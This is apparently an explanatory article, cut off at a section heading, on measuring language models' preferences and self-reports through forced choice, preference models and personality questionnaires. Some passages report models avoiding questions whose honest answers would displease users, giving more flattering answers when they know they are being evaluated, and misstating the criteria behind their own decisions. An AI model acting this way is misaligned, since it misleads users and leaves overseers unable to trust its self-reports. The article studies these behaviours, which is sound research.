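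GPT-3's best score fits this account. It chose "contains W and W′" correctly 83.7% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.4. If stating the rule means picking it over 999 rivals, a model with that d′ would state it correctly about 4% of the time and would fail 20 times in a row nearly half the time. A score of 84% on the choice and zero correct answers in free text could therefore reflect the same knowledge. But the account cannot explain a score of 8%, because a model should score at least 50% even if it knows nothing about the rule.

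The number of rival rules is only a guess, and real rivals are not independent. Whatever supports "contains 'lizard'" would tend to support "starts with 'lizard'" too. A model also writes its answer piece by piece, and one wrong piece can make the whole rule false. After training on explanations, GPT-3 often named the right word but got the rest wrong. For "contains the word 'throw' at least 3 times", it wrote that the input repeats "throw" and contains "throw". Partial knowledge like this gets no credit in free text, but in a two-way choice it is enough to reject any option that names a different word.

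The form of the question does not always explain why a model reports its own rule poorly. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) followed a model with 32 billion parameters as it learned a set of randomly generated preferences. Early in training, its choices scored 0.82, but the faithfulness of its reports was only about 0.25. Later, its choices had improved slightly, to 0.92, while the faithfulness of its reports had risen to 0.83, although the training never included reports. If the question format stayed the same, it can't explain this change. When the researchers removed the trained layers one by one, the later version reacted five or six layers sooner than the earlier one. They suggest that for reports to be accurate, training must move the representation of the preferences to the right place in the network. On this view, the early model had less access to a criterion that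 it already followed.

### Why not ask yes or no?

A researcher could also show the model a single rule and ask whether it is the right one. In signal detection terms, the model agrees if the rule's support exceeds some threshold. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to people who have to say whether they have seen an item before. If *c* is the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two distributions, then

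P(yes | true rule) = Φ(d′/2 − c) and P(yes | false rule) = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

With d′ again at 2, a model with a low threshold, c = −1, accepts the true rule 98% of the time but also accepts a false one 50% of the time. A model with c = 1 accepts the true rule 50% of the time and the false one 2% of the time. Both models distinguish the true rule from the false one equally well, but the first accepts either rule more often. A researcher who asked only about the true rule would wrongly conclude that the first model was better at identifying it.

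An advantage of a two-way forced choice is that the model only has to compare the options, so its threshold for accepting an option doesn't affect its answer. The model may still favour one position in the list, so the researcher has to vary the order.

### GPT-4 and later models

Sherburn and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning, giving them 64 labelled strings in the prompt from which to work out the rule. They averaged each model's results over the three types of rule on which it classified ordinary strings best. GPT-4 chose the correct statement of the rule every time and wrote a correct one 72% of the time. It labelled 100% of ordinary strings and 93% of altered ones correctly.

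GPT-3, by contrast, wrote a correct rule 7% of the time but scored 45% on the two-way choice, which was indistinguishable from guessing. Recognising a rule therefore isn't always easier than writing one. Answering a multiple-choice question takes a separate skill, and this version of GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions. A low score on a forced choice may reflect trouble with the format.

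Because the labelled strings were in the prompt, these results mostly show how well a model can infer a rule from examples. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) removed the examples from the prompt. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". The distances implied that City 50337 was, say, Paris, but the training text did not include this fact. When asked which city it was, the models wrote the right name 56% of the time on average. They could also pick out the right city and country from lists of close neighbours.

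So models can sometimes write down what they have inferred in training, at least when the answer is a single familiar name. Another experiment in the same paper shows that giving a model a list of options doesn't guarantee that it can identify what it learned. GPT-3.5 was trained to produce outputs from a hidden mixture of two functions, chosen from a set of five, and the training data did not name the functions. The model learned to produce the outputs almost perfectly but did poorly at identifying the two functions in a multiple-choice question, though still better than the baseline.

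No known experiment gives separate scores for choosing and writing on the same planted criterion in a model from 2025 or 2026. Bozoukov and colleagues came close with a model they trained to get the user to say "ring". They asked it to pick the word from a list of ten, define the word, and name a film with the word in its title. The last two tasks supplied no options. But they published only a combined score for all their questions, so the formats can't be compared. The size of the gap between recognition and production in current models is therefore still unknown.

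### What the options give away

Asking the model the same question before fine-tuning gives a baseline for how much the options help. This baseline can be misleading because models that have not been fine-tuned often refuse to answer. *Connecting the Dots* warns that these refusals make their scores artificially low, which makes the fine-tuned model look better than it is.

*Connecting the Dots* mostly used a stricter baseline. One of its models had learned 19 functions, each under its own meaningless name. To test whether this model knew that a particular name stood for x + 14, the paper compared how often the model gave that definition for the right name and for the other names. If the model tended to answer "x + 14" whatever the name, the baseline would rise too.

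The same idea works for a two-way choice. A researcher could fine-tune one model on "contains 'lizard'" and another on "starts with 'lizard'", then give both the same question with those two options. If neither model has access to its rule and both pick "contains" 80% of the time because it sounds more natural, the first will score 80% and the second 20%, for an average of 50%. The average can rise above 50% only if the two models answer differently, so a shared preference for one wording cannot inflate it.

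This comparison can also detect knowledge too weak to determine the model's answer. *Connecting the Dots* describes models fine-tuned on tosses of a biased coin that landed heads with probability 0.7 or 0.8. The models were not very accurate when asked about the bias, but those trained on the 0.8 coin gave the answer "0.8" a consistently higher probability than those trained on the 0.7 coin. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell from these probabilities alone which coin a GPT-3.5 model had been trained on.

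### Choosing by resemblance

Sherburn and colleagues also object to their own two-way test because the model may pick whichever option most resembles the strings in the prompt. If "lizard" appears in half the strings and one option mentions "lizard" while the other mentions "candle", the model can choose correctly without knowing the rule.

Removing the labelled strings from the prompt eliminates the most direct form of this shortcut. A model could still favour "lizard" because the word appeared so often in training, so the wrong option has to closely resemble the right one. If the right option is "contains 'lizard'", then "starts with 'lizard'" is a better wrong option than "contains 'candle'", because the model can't rule it out just by being more familiar with "lizard". The options should also be similar in length and style. In the city experiment, the wrong answers included the nearest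 capitals and other cities in the same country.

Offering a model alternatives that are increasingly similar to its actual rule can show how much of the rule it recognises. If it rejects a rule about the wrong word, "candle", but cannot choose between "contains" and "starts with" for the right word, it has probably learned which word matters but can't report how. Testing it only with very different alternatives would have made its knowledge look more complete than it was.

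Close rivals are useful as answer options only if some training examples fit one rule but not the other. Suppose the two rules are "contains 'lizard'" and "starts with 'lizard'", and half the training strings contain "lizard", with equal probability in each of the five places. The rules then give different labels to the 40% of strings that have "lizard" in second place or later. The chance that ten random strings all fit both rules is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But if "lizard" always came first in training, both rules would fit every string, and neither option would be wrong given the evidence the model had.

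### When the true rule is missing

Even with a planted criterion, the model may have learned a slightly different rule from the intended one. The true rule may then be missing from the list, and the option counted as correct may only approximate it. Sherburn and colleagues found signs of this mismatch when they left one kind of alteration out of the fine-tuning and tested the model on it. The model scored above 90% on only six of the ten types when the strings had extra spaces, and on only three when they had Markdown formatting, such as asterisks around a word.

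To check whether any option accurately describes the model's behaviour, the researcher can compare the options' predictions with the model's labels on strings where the options predict different labels. If the best option predicts only 70% of those labels, the list lacks an accurate description, however confidently the model chooses from it. The researcher can also leave the intended rule out of some questions. If the model then picks another option just as consistently as it picked the intended rule, its consistency is not evidence that it recognised the intended rule.

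*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests written rules by behaviour. One model labels texts according to a hidden instruction, and a second model tries to reconstruct the instruction from the labelled texts. The first model then labels new texts using the reconstruction, and the researchers measure how well these labels agree with those it gives under the original instruction. They don't judge the reconstruction by its wording because the labelled texts contain traces of the original phrasing, so the second model can write something that sounds like the rule without being able to apply it.

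Some criteria may have no accurate short description to put on a list. Spangher and colleagues tried about 1,200 concepts and found that models conveyed simple local patterns well, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Concepts tied to identity and social groups, such as "comic voice", seemed likely to remain difficult even for much larger models. People often agreed about those concepts, so the difficulty was in conveying them between models. If nobody planted the criterion, the researcher also has to find candidate descriptions before the model can choose among them.

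## How can criteria be inferred from many choices?

A researcher can also infer a model's criterion from forced choices, without asking the model about it. The model chooses between concrete options, such as two flats, and the researcher estimates from many choices how much each feature of a flat affects the model's decisions. This works even if the model can't put its criterion into words. The researcher can also compare the estimate with the model's description of its criterion, whether or not anyone deliberately trained that criterion into the model.

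### A formula for choices

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace back to a paper by Zermelo from 1929. It gives each option *i* a number u_i, called its *utility*, and assumes that only the difference between two utilities matters:

P(i over j) = σ(u_i − u_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

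The *logistic function* σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% for a utility difference of 0, 73% for 1 and 88% for 2. "Utility" is only a summary of choices and doesn't imply that the model enjoys anything. Researchers estimate the utilities by *maximum likelihood*, which means finding the values that make the observed choices most probable.

Utilities rank the options but don't explain the ranking. To estimate the criterion itself, the researcher describes each option by its attributes and replaces its utility with a weighted sum of them:

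P(A over B) = σ(Σ w·(x_A − x_B)).

Here A and B are the two options, x_A and x_B are their amounts of one attribute, and *w* is that attribute's weight. Σ adds up the products for all the attributes. The model is more likely to pick an option with more of an attribute if the weight is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The weights are the estimated criterion, and they also predict choices between options the model has never seen. Psychologists score some forced-choice questionnaires with related formulas, in which the attributes are hidden traits of the person.

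### Two flats

Suppose a model chooses between flats that differ only in size and noise. One unit of size is 10 square metres and one unit of noise is 5 decibels. When flat A is one unit larger than flat B and equally noisy, the model picks A 88% of the time. The weight of size must then satisfy σ(w_size) = 0.88, so

w_size = ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2.

When A is one unit larger and also one unit noisier, the model picks it 73% of the time. This gives

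w_size + w_noise = ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1,

so noise has a weight of about −1.

Testing the formula requires a third pair, because two weights can reproduce any two percentages. If A is one unit larger and two units noisier, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0, and the model should pick A 50% of the time. With 100 questions, a result from about 40% to 60% would be consistent with this prediction, but 10% would not. The formula assumes that each extra unit of noise matters as much as the last, which would be false for a model that tolerates some noise but rejects any flat above a certain level.

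The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose. Several models strongly favoured one position, so the researchers added a constant α to the sum to account for this. If α is 0.5, a model choosing between two identical flats picks the one in the favoured position 62% of the time. A researcher who neither included the constant nor varied the order would attribute that preference to whatever the flat in that position happened to have more of.

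### What the choices leave open

Even an unlimited number of choices would not determine the overall scale of the weights. The model can be treated as picking A whenever the weighted sum exceeds a random number drawn anew for each question. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) points out that multiplying the weights and the random number by the same positive constant changes no choice. Researchers therefore fix the amount of randomness by convention, as the formula above does, and interpret the ratios of the weights. For the flats, the ratio means that one extra unit of size makes up for two extra units of noise. A model that reports weights of 80 and −40 describes this trade-off as accurately as one that reports 20 and −10. If a second model has fitted weights of 4 and −2, both attributes may influence its choices more strongly, or it may just choose less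 randomly.

Correlated attributes are another obstacle. Suppose that in every question the larger flat is noisier by as many units as it is larger. The choices then reveal only the sum of the two weights, which is 1. Weights of 2 and −1 fit, but so do 1 and 0, or 5 and −4. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for avoiding this, based on the rank of a matrix. Roughly, it must be impossible to calculate any column of the data from the others. The same problem arises if each flat also gets its own utility, because, as Fang and colleagues note, the utilities can absorb any attribute that stays the same from one comparison to the next. A researcher questioning a model writes the flats and so can vary size and noise independently, whereas an economist studying real tenants has to accept whatever flats the market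 offers.

Attributes that nobody listed are harder to protect against. Suppose the list includes size but not natural light. The model may choose flats for their light and not their size, but if the larger flats in the questions also have more windows, the fit will give size a weight that belongs to light. Its predictions will look good until a question includes a large, dark flat. Varying size independently of the windows would correct the weight of size, but it would not show a researcher who has never thought of light that light matters. Options written in ordinary language always have unlisted attributes, including their length and the quality of the writing.

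The last obstacle is that a model may always give the same answer. If it picks the larger flat every time, a weight of 5 on size gives each of those choices a probability of 99.3%, and a weight of 10 raises this to 99.995%. A larger weight always fits better, so there is no best one. Butler and Whelan's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes how to identify the comparisons that cause this. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result that the basic Bradley-Terry model has finite estimates only if, however the options are divided into two groups, some option in each group has beaten an option in the other.

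Researchers usually get around this by pulling the weights towards zero or by adding a few made-up observations. In an experiment where models chose between a short and a long version of the same task, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues added made-up choices, half in each direction, at the shortest and longest lengths. The fit then produces a finite estimate, but it depends partly on the correction. Suppose the researcher adds one win and one loss for the larger flat. The estimated weight is ln(11/1) ≈ 2.4 if the model picked that flat 10 times out of 10, but ln(101/1) ≈ 4.6 if it picked it 100 times out of 100, even though it chose the larger flat every time in both cases.

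A model that always answers the same comparison the same way can still reveal its trade-offs. If it always accepts 1.9 extra units of noise for one extra unit of size but never accepts 2.1, a unit of size counts for about twice as much as a unit of noise. Its choices show this ratio but not how strong the preference is.

### Asking a model for its weights

Since the weights are numbers, a researcher can ask the model to state its weights and compare its answer with the fitted values. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability*, using weights they had planted in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They fine-tuned both models to make decisions on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of decision. For example, Macbeth chose between flats, and Jason Bourne chose between central vacuum systems. For each kind of decision, the two options always differed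 on the same five attributes, which for vacuum systems included suction power and noise.

For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. In the training examples, each character always chose the option with the higher weighted sum. The training data contained 50 such choices per character, or 5,000 in total, but did not include the weights.

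The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices per character and fitted weights to them with the formula above. The fitted weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect linear match and 0 no linear relationship. So the models had largely learned the criteria. They could learn only the ratios between weights from the training choices, because multiplying all five of Macbeth's weights by ten would not have changed any of his choices.

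To get the reports, the researchers showed the models two options as before but asked them to state how heavily they weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, without giving their decision. They did this in ten separate conversations per character and averaged the answers. The table shows how well these reports matched the weights fitted to the models' choices.

| Reports compared with fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
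|---|---|---|
| Planted criteria, reports from the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted criteria, after fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted criteria, after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Criteria nobody planted, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Criteria nobody planted, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row is the baseline for the second. The original models, asked the same question, gave answers almost unrelated to the planted criteria, so the fine-tuned models weren't just guessing what people usually want. But a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the fitted weights unexplained. Some of this must be error in the fitted weights, which were estimated from only 50 choices per character. The question also named the five attributes, so the models had to supply only a sign and a size for each. That is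 much easier than writing out a rule, which GPT-3 failed to do 200 times when Sherburn and colleagues asked it to.

For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves, so the models could not have memorised the answers they were tested on. The researchers used the planted weights, not the fitted ones, as the correct answers. A model's departures from the planted weights probably reflect common sense, such as a preference for large flats, and the researchers didn't want the training to succeed merely by teaching the models to report those departures.

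The last two rows concern 100 new characters without planted criteria, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The researchers fitted weights to 100 choices per character and found that training on reports about the planted criteria also improved reports about the new characters' criteria. For comparison, they cite about 0.80 as the highest correlation observed between people's stated weights and the weights behind their choices.

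### Access or inference?

The models could not have inferred their weights from their own choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation. Fine-tuning on choices alone made their reports much more accurate. This is enough to show that the models had access to these weights, though access doesn't imply awareness.

How fine-tuning had this effect is unclear. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect, and suggest that fine-tuning on choices may also have produced a tendency to state the matching weights. Alternatively, the models may have inferred the weights during training. A model that has learned how Macbeth chooses could infer what Macbeth values, just as GPT-3.5 inferred from distances that "City 50337" was Paris. This knowledge about the character would not necessarily be linked to the calculation that produces the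 choices. The use of 100 characters makes this explanation quite plausible. One could test it by directly altering the calculation behind Macbeth's choices and checking whether the reported weights change to match.

The results for Jean Valjean are weaker evidence of access than the results for planted weights. Both his choices and the reports about them could come from the same general beliefs about what such a man would want for breakfast, and the reports were already fairly accurate before the extra training. The training may have improved the models' access to their weights, but it may also have taught them to turn ordinary beliefs into numbers between −100 and 100. A useful control would have a different model guess the weights from the same description. If its guesses matched the first model's choices as well as the first model's own reports did, there would be no reason to think that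 the first model was using private information.

### Utilities without attributes

Someone who doesn't know which attributes matter can still estimate utilities for whole outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) estimated them for 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. For most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the outcomes and combined the results.

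They used a Thurstonian model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry. The utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², so that

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(s_x² + s_y²)).

If both variances are 1, this formula reduces to Φ(d′/√2), the accuracy given earlier for a two-way choice. The variance can differ between outcomes because the model may rank some less consistently than others.

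With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about ten times each. Mazeika and colleagues started with a random selection of pairs, fitted the utilities, and then chose further pairs whose estimated means were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few questions so far. They repeated this several times. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the same method to 144 scenarios, a set small enough to cover all 10,296 pairs, which took 102,960 questions.

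A single ranking can describe a model's choices only if they are reasonably consistent. If a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, no set of utilities can reproduce its preferences. Random choices would form such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models in *Utility Engineering* did so in less than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting, and did so better for larger models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict much of the ranking from the models' internal states.

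To get from a ranking to something more like a criterion, they estimated exchange rates. For N units of some good X, such as N lives saved in a given country, they fitted the curve

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X,

and then calculated which quantities of two goods had the same utility. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such a preference if someone asks it outright.

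The logarithm can make a mild preference look extreme. Suppose, as an invented example, that *a* is 0.2 for both countries and every utility has a variance of 1. An exchange rate of ten to one then means that the utilities differ by 0.2 × ln(10) ≈ 0.46 when the numbers of lives are equal. The model would favour one country in only 63% of direct comparisons. An exchange rate is therefore hard to interpret without the percentages from direct comparisons.

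### Choices with consequences

Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as mainly measuring stated preferences, since the model says which outcome it would prefer and its answer has no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues consider this a weakness, so their models had to do the tasks they chose. In one of their experiments, the models picked which of two questions to answer. The researchers described 514 questions by 15 features and estimated a weight for each level of each feature, much as in the example of the flats.

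One of these features was whether an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Models would choose a question rated high on this feature only about 14% of the time over an otherwise identical question at the reference level. All 20 models avoided such questions. The researchers call this covert sycophancy, because a model can avoid displeasing someone without giving a dishonest answer.

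Features like this are much harder to measure than square metres. The 20 models rated the questions themselves, and their agreement was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The main results used each model's own ratings. When the researchers used the most common rating instead, the new weights correlated at only 0.64 with the old ones. So the estimated weight of a vague attribute depends considerably on who rates how much of it an option has.

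### Costs implied by decisions

Many decisions depend on what the model believes as well as what it values. A model that diagnoses a disease may think the disease is likely, or may think the disease is unlikely but consider a missed case very serious. The diagnosis alone doesn't distinguish these explanations. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models for a decision about a patient and, in a separate conversation, for the probability *p* that the patient has the disease.

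The model could diagnose the disease, rule it out, or defer the decision, so the question was constrained but not a strict forced choice. The expected costs of these decisions depend on *p* and on the unknown costs of a false positive (c_FP), a false negative (c_FN) and deferring (c_defer). The last column of the table gives an example with costs of 1, 4 and 0.5, respectively.

| Decision | Expected cost | When it is cheapest in the example |
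|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the disease | (1 − p) × c_FP | p above 50% |
| Rule it out | p × c_FN | p below 12.5% |
| Defer | c_defer | p between 12.5% and 50% |

Researchers can work backwards from a model's decisions to the costs that would explain them. If a model rules the disease out when its probability is at most 12.5%, defers up to 50% and diagnoses the disease above that, it is acting as if a missed case were four times as bad as a false alarm. Real decisions don't follow such exact thresholds, so Yamin and colleagues assumed that the probability of each decision is proportional to e^(−expected cost), and found the costs that best explained all the decisions together. As with the flats, only the ratios between the costs are meaningful.

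They also asked the models to state the costs they would use, both in general and for specific patients. The next table shows how often each set of costs implied the decision the model made, averaged over four medical problems.

| Model | General self-report | Self-report for the specific case | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
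| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

All four models overstated how much worse they treated a missed case than a false alarm. The comparison favours the fitted costs because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions, but the advantage should be small, since there were only two ratios to adjust. A bigger concern is that some models almost always deferred under the basic prompt. A low fitted cost for deferral could then match most of their decisions without showing much about how they weigh one error against the other. For Llama, the specific self-report did almost as well as the fitted costs.

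The method also relies on the stated probabilities, which are self-reports too. Yamin and colleagues added random errors to these probabilities to test how much they affected the results. Errors of about 10% changed the typical cost ratios by no more than 2.5%, but a model that consistently overstated its probabilities could still distort the result.

Adding a probability to the prompt substantially changed the implied costs, even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate. The models then deferred less, and GPT-5 with high reasoning went from 74.6% to 100% consistency with its fitted costs. A fitted criterion therefore describes a model under a particular kind of prompt and may not apply under another.

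The costs had some predictive value beyond the original decisions. The researchers told models which costs to use and predicted the improvement from the difference between the old and new costs. These predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements. Much of the prediction error came from models that only partly adopted the costs they were given.

### Finding attributes nobody listed

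All these methods need someone to supply the attributes, outcomes or kinds of error. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) have a language model propose the attributes instead. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model judges texts by a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse method starts with the judgements and looks for a short list of principles that would reproduce them.

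The data are pairs of texts, each with a record of which one the judge preferred. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model sees one pair at a time, with the preferred text marked, and proposes several principles that might explain the preference, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
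4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs. For each pair, it answers that the principle favours the first text, favours the second or is not relevant.
5. The program discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs or do not help to reproduce the preferences. It ranks the rest by their correct answers minus their incorrect ones and keeps the best few.

The researchers then run a further test of the finished list on pairs they did not use to find the principles. A model judges these pairs using the principles, and the researchers count how often it agrees with the original judgements.

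Findeis and colleagues first checked the method on data with known rules. One set of 30 pairs followed three arbitrary principles: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon to raspberry ice cream. The principles it found were often close to the true ones. They then took human judgements of AI-written answers and reversed every one, so that a model relying on its ordinary sense of quality would usually be wrong. With 65 pairs for finding principles and 65 for testing, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed judgements 27% of the time without the principles and 66% with them. With 324 pairs for each purpose, the figures were 34% and 61%.

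A low score on new pairs doesn't necessarily mean that the principles are wrong. GPT-3.5 received the same principles for the reversed judgements and did no better than chance, apparently because it could not follow instructions that went against its usual preferences. The score therefore depends on both the principles and the model applying them. The method can also find only principles that the proposing model suggests. Given examples of the table lookup with Greek letters, that model might never suggest subtraction.

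The method can nevertheless find attributes that a researcher would not have listed. In one collection of human judgements, the principle of choosing the answer with a numbered list applied to only 12% of the pairs, but it matched the human choice in 73% of those. The method needs only pairs and preferences, so a researcher can also apply it to the choices of a language model whose criterion is unknown. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, builds on the method to measure personality traits that models show in their answers. A researcher could also treat each principle the method finds as an attribute and estimate its weight, an extension that Findeis and colleagues consider promising.

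A principle inferred from judgements can match them without having caused them, and several different lists of principles may fit equally well. For example, people who seem to prefer longer answers may be choosing the more informative ones. Researchers often can't go back and check this with past human judgements, but they can test a model on new pairs. If "choose the brighter flat" predicts a model's choices, the next step is to offer it flats that differ only in light.

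## Does forced choice reduce flattering answers?

Many questions about a model's own character have an obviously flattering answer, unlike a choice between two flats. *Socially desirable responding* means giving the answer that makes a good impression instead of the accurate one. In *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format*, Frick (2021) distinguishes two kinds of distortion in people's answers: faking, which is motivated, as when a job applicant wants to impress, and unintentional distortion, as when someone has too high an opinion of themselves. A model's answers don't reveal a motive, so "socially desirable responding" here describes only the answers.

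### Why rating scales invite it

Most personality questionnaires use a *Likert scale*, on which the respondent rates each statement separately, for example from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 7 ("very accurate"). One high rating doesn't rule out another, so a respondent who wants to look good can give a flattering answer to every statement, such as 7 to both "Complete tasks successfully" and "Treat all people equally".

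Researchers often give models questionnaires on the Big Five, the five broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports average scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Trait | A high score suggests | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Curiosity and imagination | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
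| Conscientiousness | Care and persistence | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | Sociability | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | Consideration for others | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | Worry and irritability | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

The models' scores are more flattering than the human averages on every trait except extraversion. These scores could still be accurate, since a model that works carefully and stays polite may deserve high scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness.

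Better evidence comes from changing the situation while keeping the model the same. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* varied how many Big Five questions a model received in one conversation. Models from four developers skewed their answers towards the desirable end. In Stanford HAI's interview *large language models just want be liked*, one of the researchers compares this to talking to an average person who, after five questions, is suddenly in the 90th percentile for extraversion. Shuffling or paraphrasing the questions made no difference. Rewording them so that a higher score was less desirable reduced the skew only slightly.

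O'Malley, in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses*, found a similar effect when OpenAI models filled in health questionnaires. Telling the models about the evaluation lowered their average depression and anxiety scores by up to 11.9 points. Whatever these scores mean for a model, they should not depend on whether it knows about the evaluation.

### Taking away the flattering answer

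Suppose a respondent has to say which statement describes it better, "Complete tasks successfully" or "Treat all people equally". The two sound equally good, so wanting to impress gives it no reason to prefer either, and its actual tendencies can decide the answer. The same is true of two equally bad statements, such as "Shirk my duties" and "Get back at others".

Forcing a choice prevents flattering answers only if the two statements are about equally desirable. Given "Respect others" and "Am the life of the party", a respondent who wants to impress will choose respect, because most people value it more. A lively but disrespectful character would therefore give the same answer as a respectful one.

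Li, Shi and colleagues gave forced-choice personality tests to six models in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) later argued in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* that forced choice still lets respondents pick the flattering option unless researchers match the statements carefully, and that existing versions often use rough scoring rules. They built a questionnaire to address both problems.

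The researchers started with 98 statements from a public Big Five questionnaire. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated every statement 30 times, from 1 to 9, on how desirable it would be as a description of an adult. The researchers averaged the 60 ratings for each statement. An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs, each combining statements about two different traits, with each trait appearing in 12 pairs. The program first minimised the largest gap in desirability within any pair, then reduced the remaining gaps. The largest gap was 0.18 points and the mean was 0.03.

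The statements about tasks and equal treatment both scored 9.00, and the program paired them. "Respect others" also scored 9.00, but "Am the life of the party" scored 6.47, so the program gave them different partners.

### Fifty characters, four questionnaires each

To test whether the pairs work, Okada and colleagues needed respondents whose true personalities they knew. They generated 50 synthetic personas by drawing five trait scores for each from a normal distribution, with correlations between traits like those in people. They turned each score into a sentence of adjectives, with words such as "extremely" or "a bit" to show its strength. They then gave the model a persona's sentences in the prompt and instructed it to answer as that person would.

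Nine models (three versions each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5) played all 50 personas. Each model completed four questionnaires per persona, one for each combination of two formats and two instructions. In one format, the model rated the 60 statements separately from 1 to 7. In the other, it compared the same statements in their 30 pairs, from 1 ("LEFT statement describes me much more accurately") to 7 (the equivalent for the right statement). Because the model could answer 4, "about the same", this *graded forced choice* is less strict than a format in which it must pick a side. For each format, the researchers told the model once to answer honestly and once to present itself in the best possible light.

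### From answers to trait scores

The simplest way to score the pairs would be to count choices, ignoring the grades and reversing neuroticism so that it measures emotional stability. Sixteen of the 30 pairs then contain two statements typical of high scorers, and the other 14 contain two typical of low scorers. A trait gains a point when the respondent picks its high statement and loses one when the respondent picks its low statement. The five scores therefore add up to 16 − 14 = 2, whatever the respondent chooses.

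Psychologists call such constant-sum scores *ipsative*. The respondent can raise one score only by lowering another, which helps reduce flattering answers. However, someone high on all five traits and someone low on all five could get identical scores, so the scores rank traits within one respondent but don't support comparisons between respondents.

Okada and colleagues instead used a Thurstonian model, which applies the idea of utilities to statements about oneself. The utility μ of a statement is the respondent's level θ on the relevant trait multiplied by a number *a*, which expresses how strongly the statement reflects that trait. For a statement typical of low scorers, *a* is negative. The answer depends on the difference between the two utilities:

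η = (μ_right − μ_left)/√2,

P(answer is *k* or higher) = σ(η − κ_(k−1)) for *k* = 2, …, 7.

The six thresholds κ₁ to κ₆ divide the scale into seven answers, and each pair has its own thresholds.

In an example with invented numbers, the left statement is "Get chores done right away", the right statement is "Make friends easily", and *a* is 1 for both. A persona one standard deviation above average in conscientiousness and one below in extraversion has utilities of 1 and −1, so η = −2/√2 ≈ −1.41. If the thresholds on either side of "about the same" are −0.5 and 0.5, the model favours chores 71% of the time, favours friends 13% and gives the middle answer 16%.

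The researchers observed only the answers, so they estimated the trait levels, strengths and thresholds together, using mild prior assumptions, including an average trait level of 0. They fitted one statistical model to all the paired answers, from every language model and under both instructions. For the ratings, they fitted a similar model in which each answer depends on the utility of one statement instead of the difference in utility between two.

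Every persona now has an honest score and a best-impression score for each trait. Subtracting the honest score gives the shift Δ, and the standardised effect is

d = (mean of Δ)/(standard deviation of Δ),

calculated across the 50 personas. For neuroticism the sign is reversed, so a positive *d* always indicates a more flattering score. If the instruction raises conscientiousness by 0.6 on average and the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.4, then *d* is 1.5.

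### Smaller shifts, less accurate profiles

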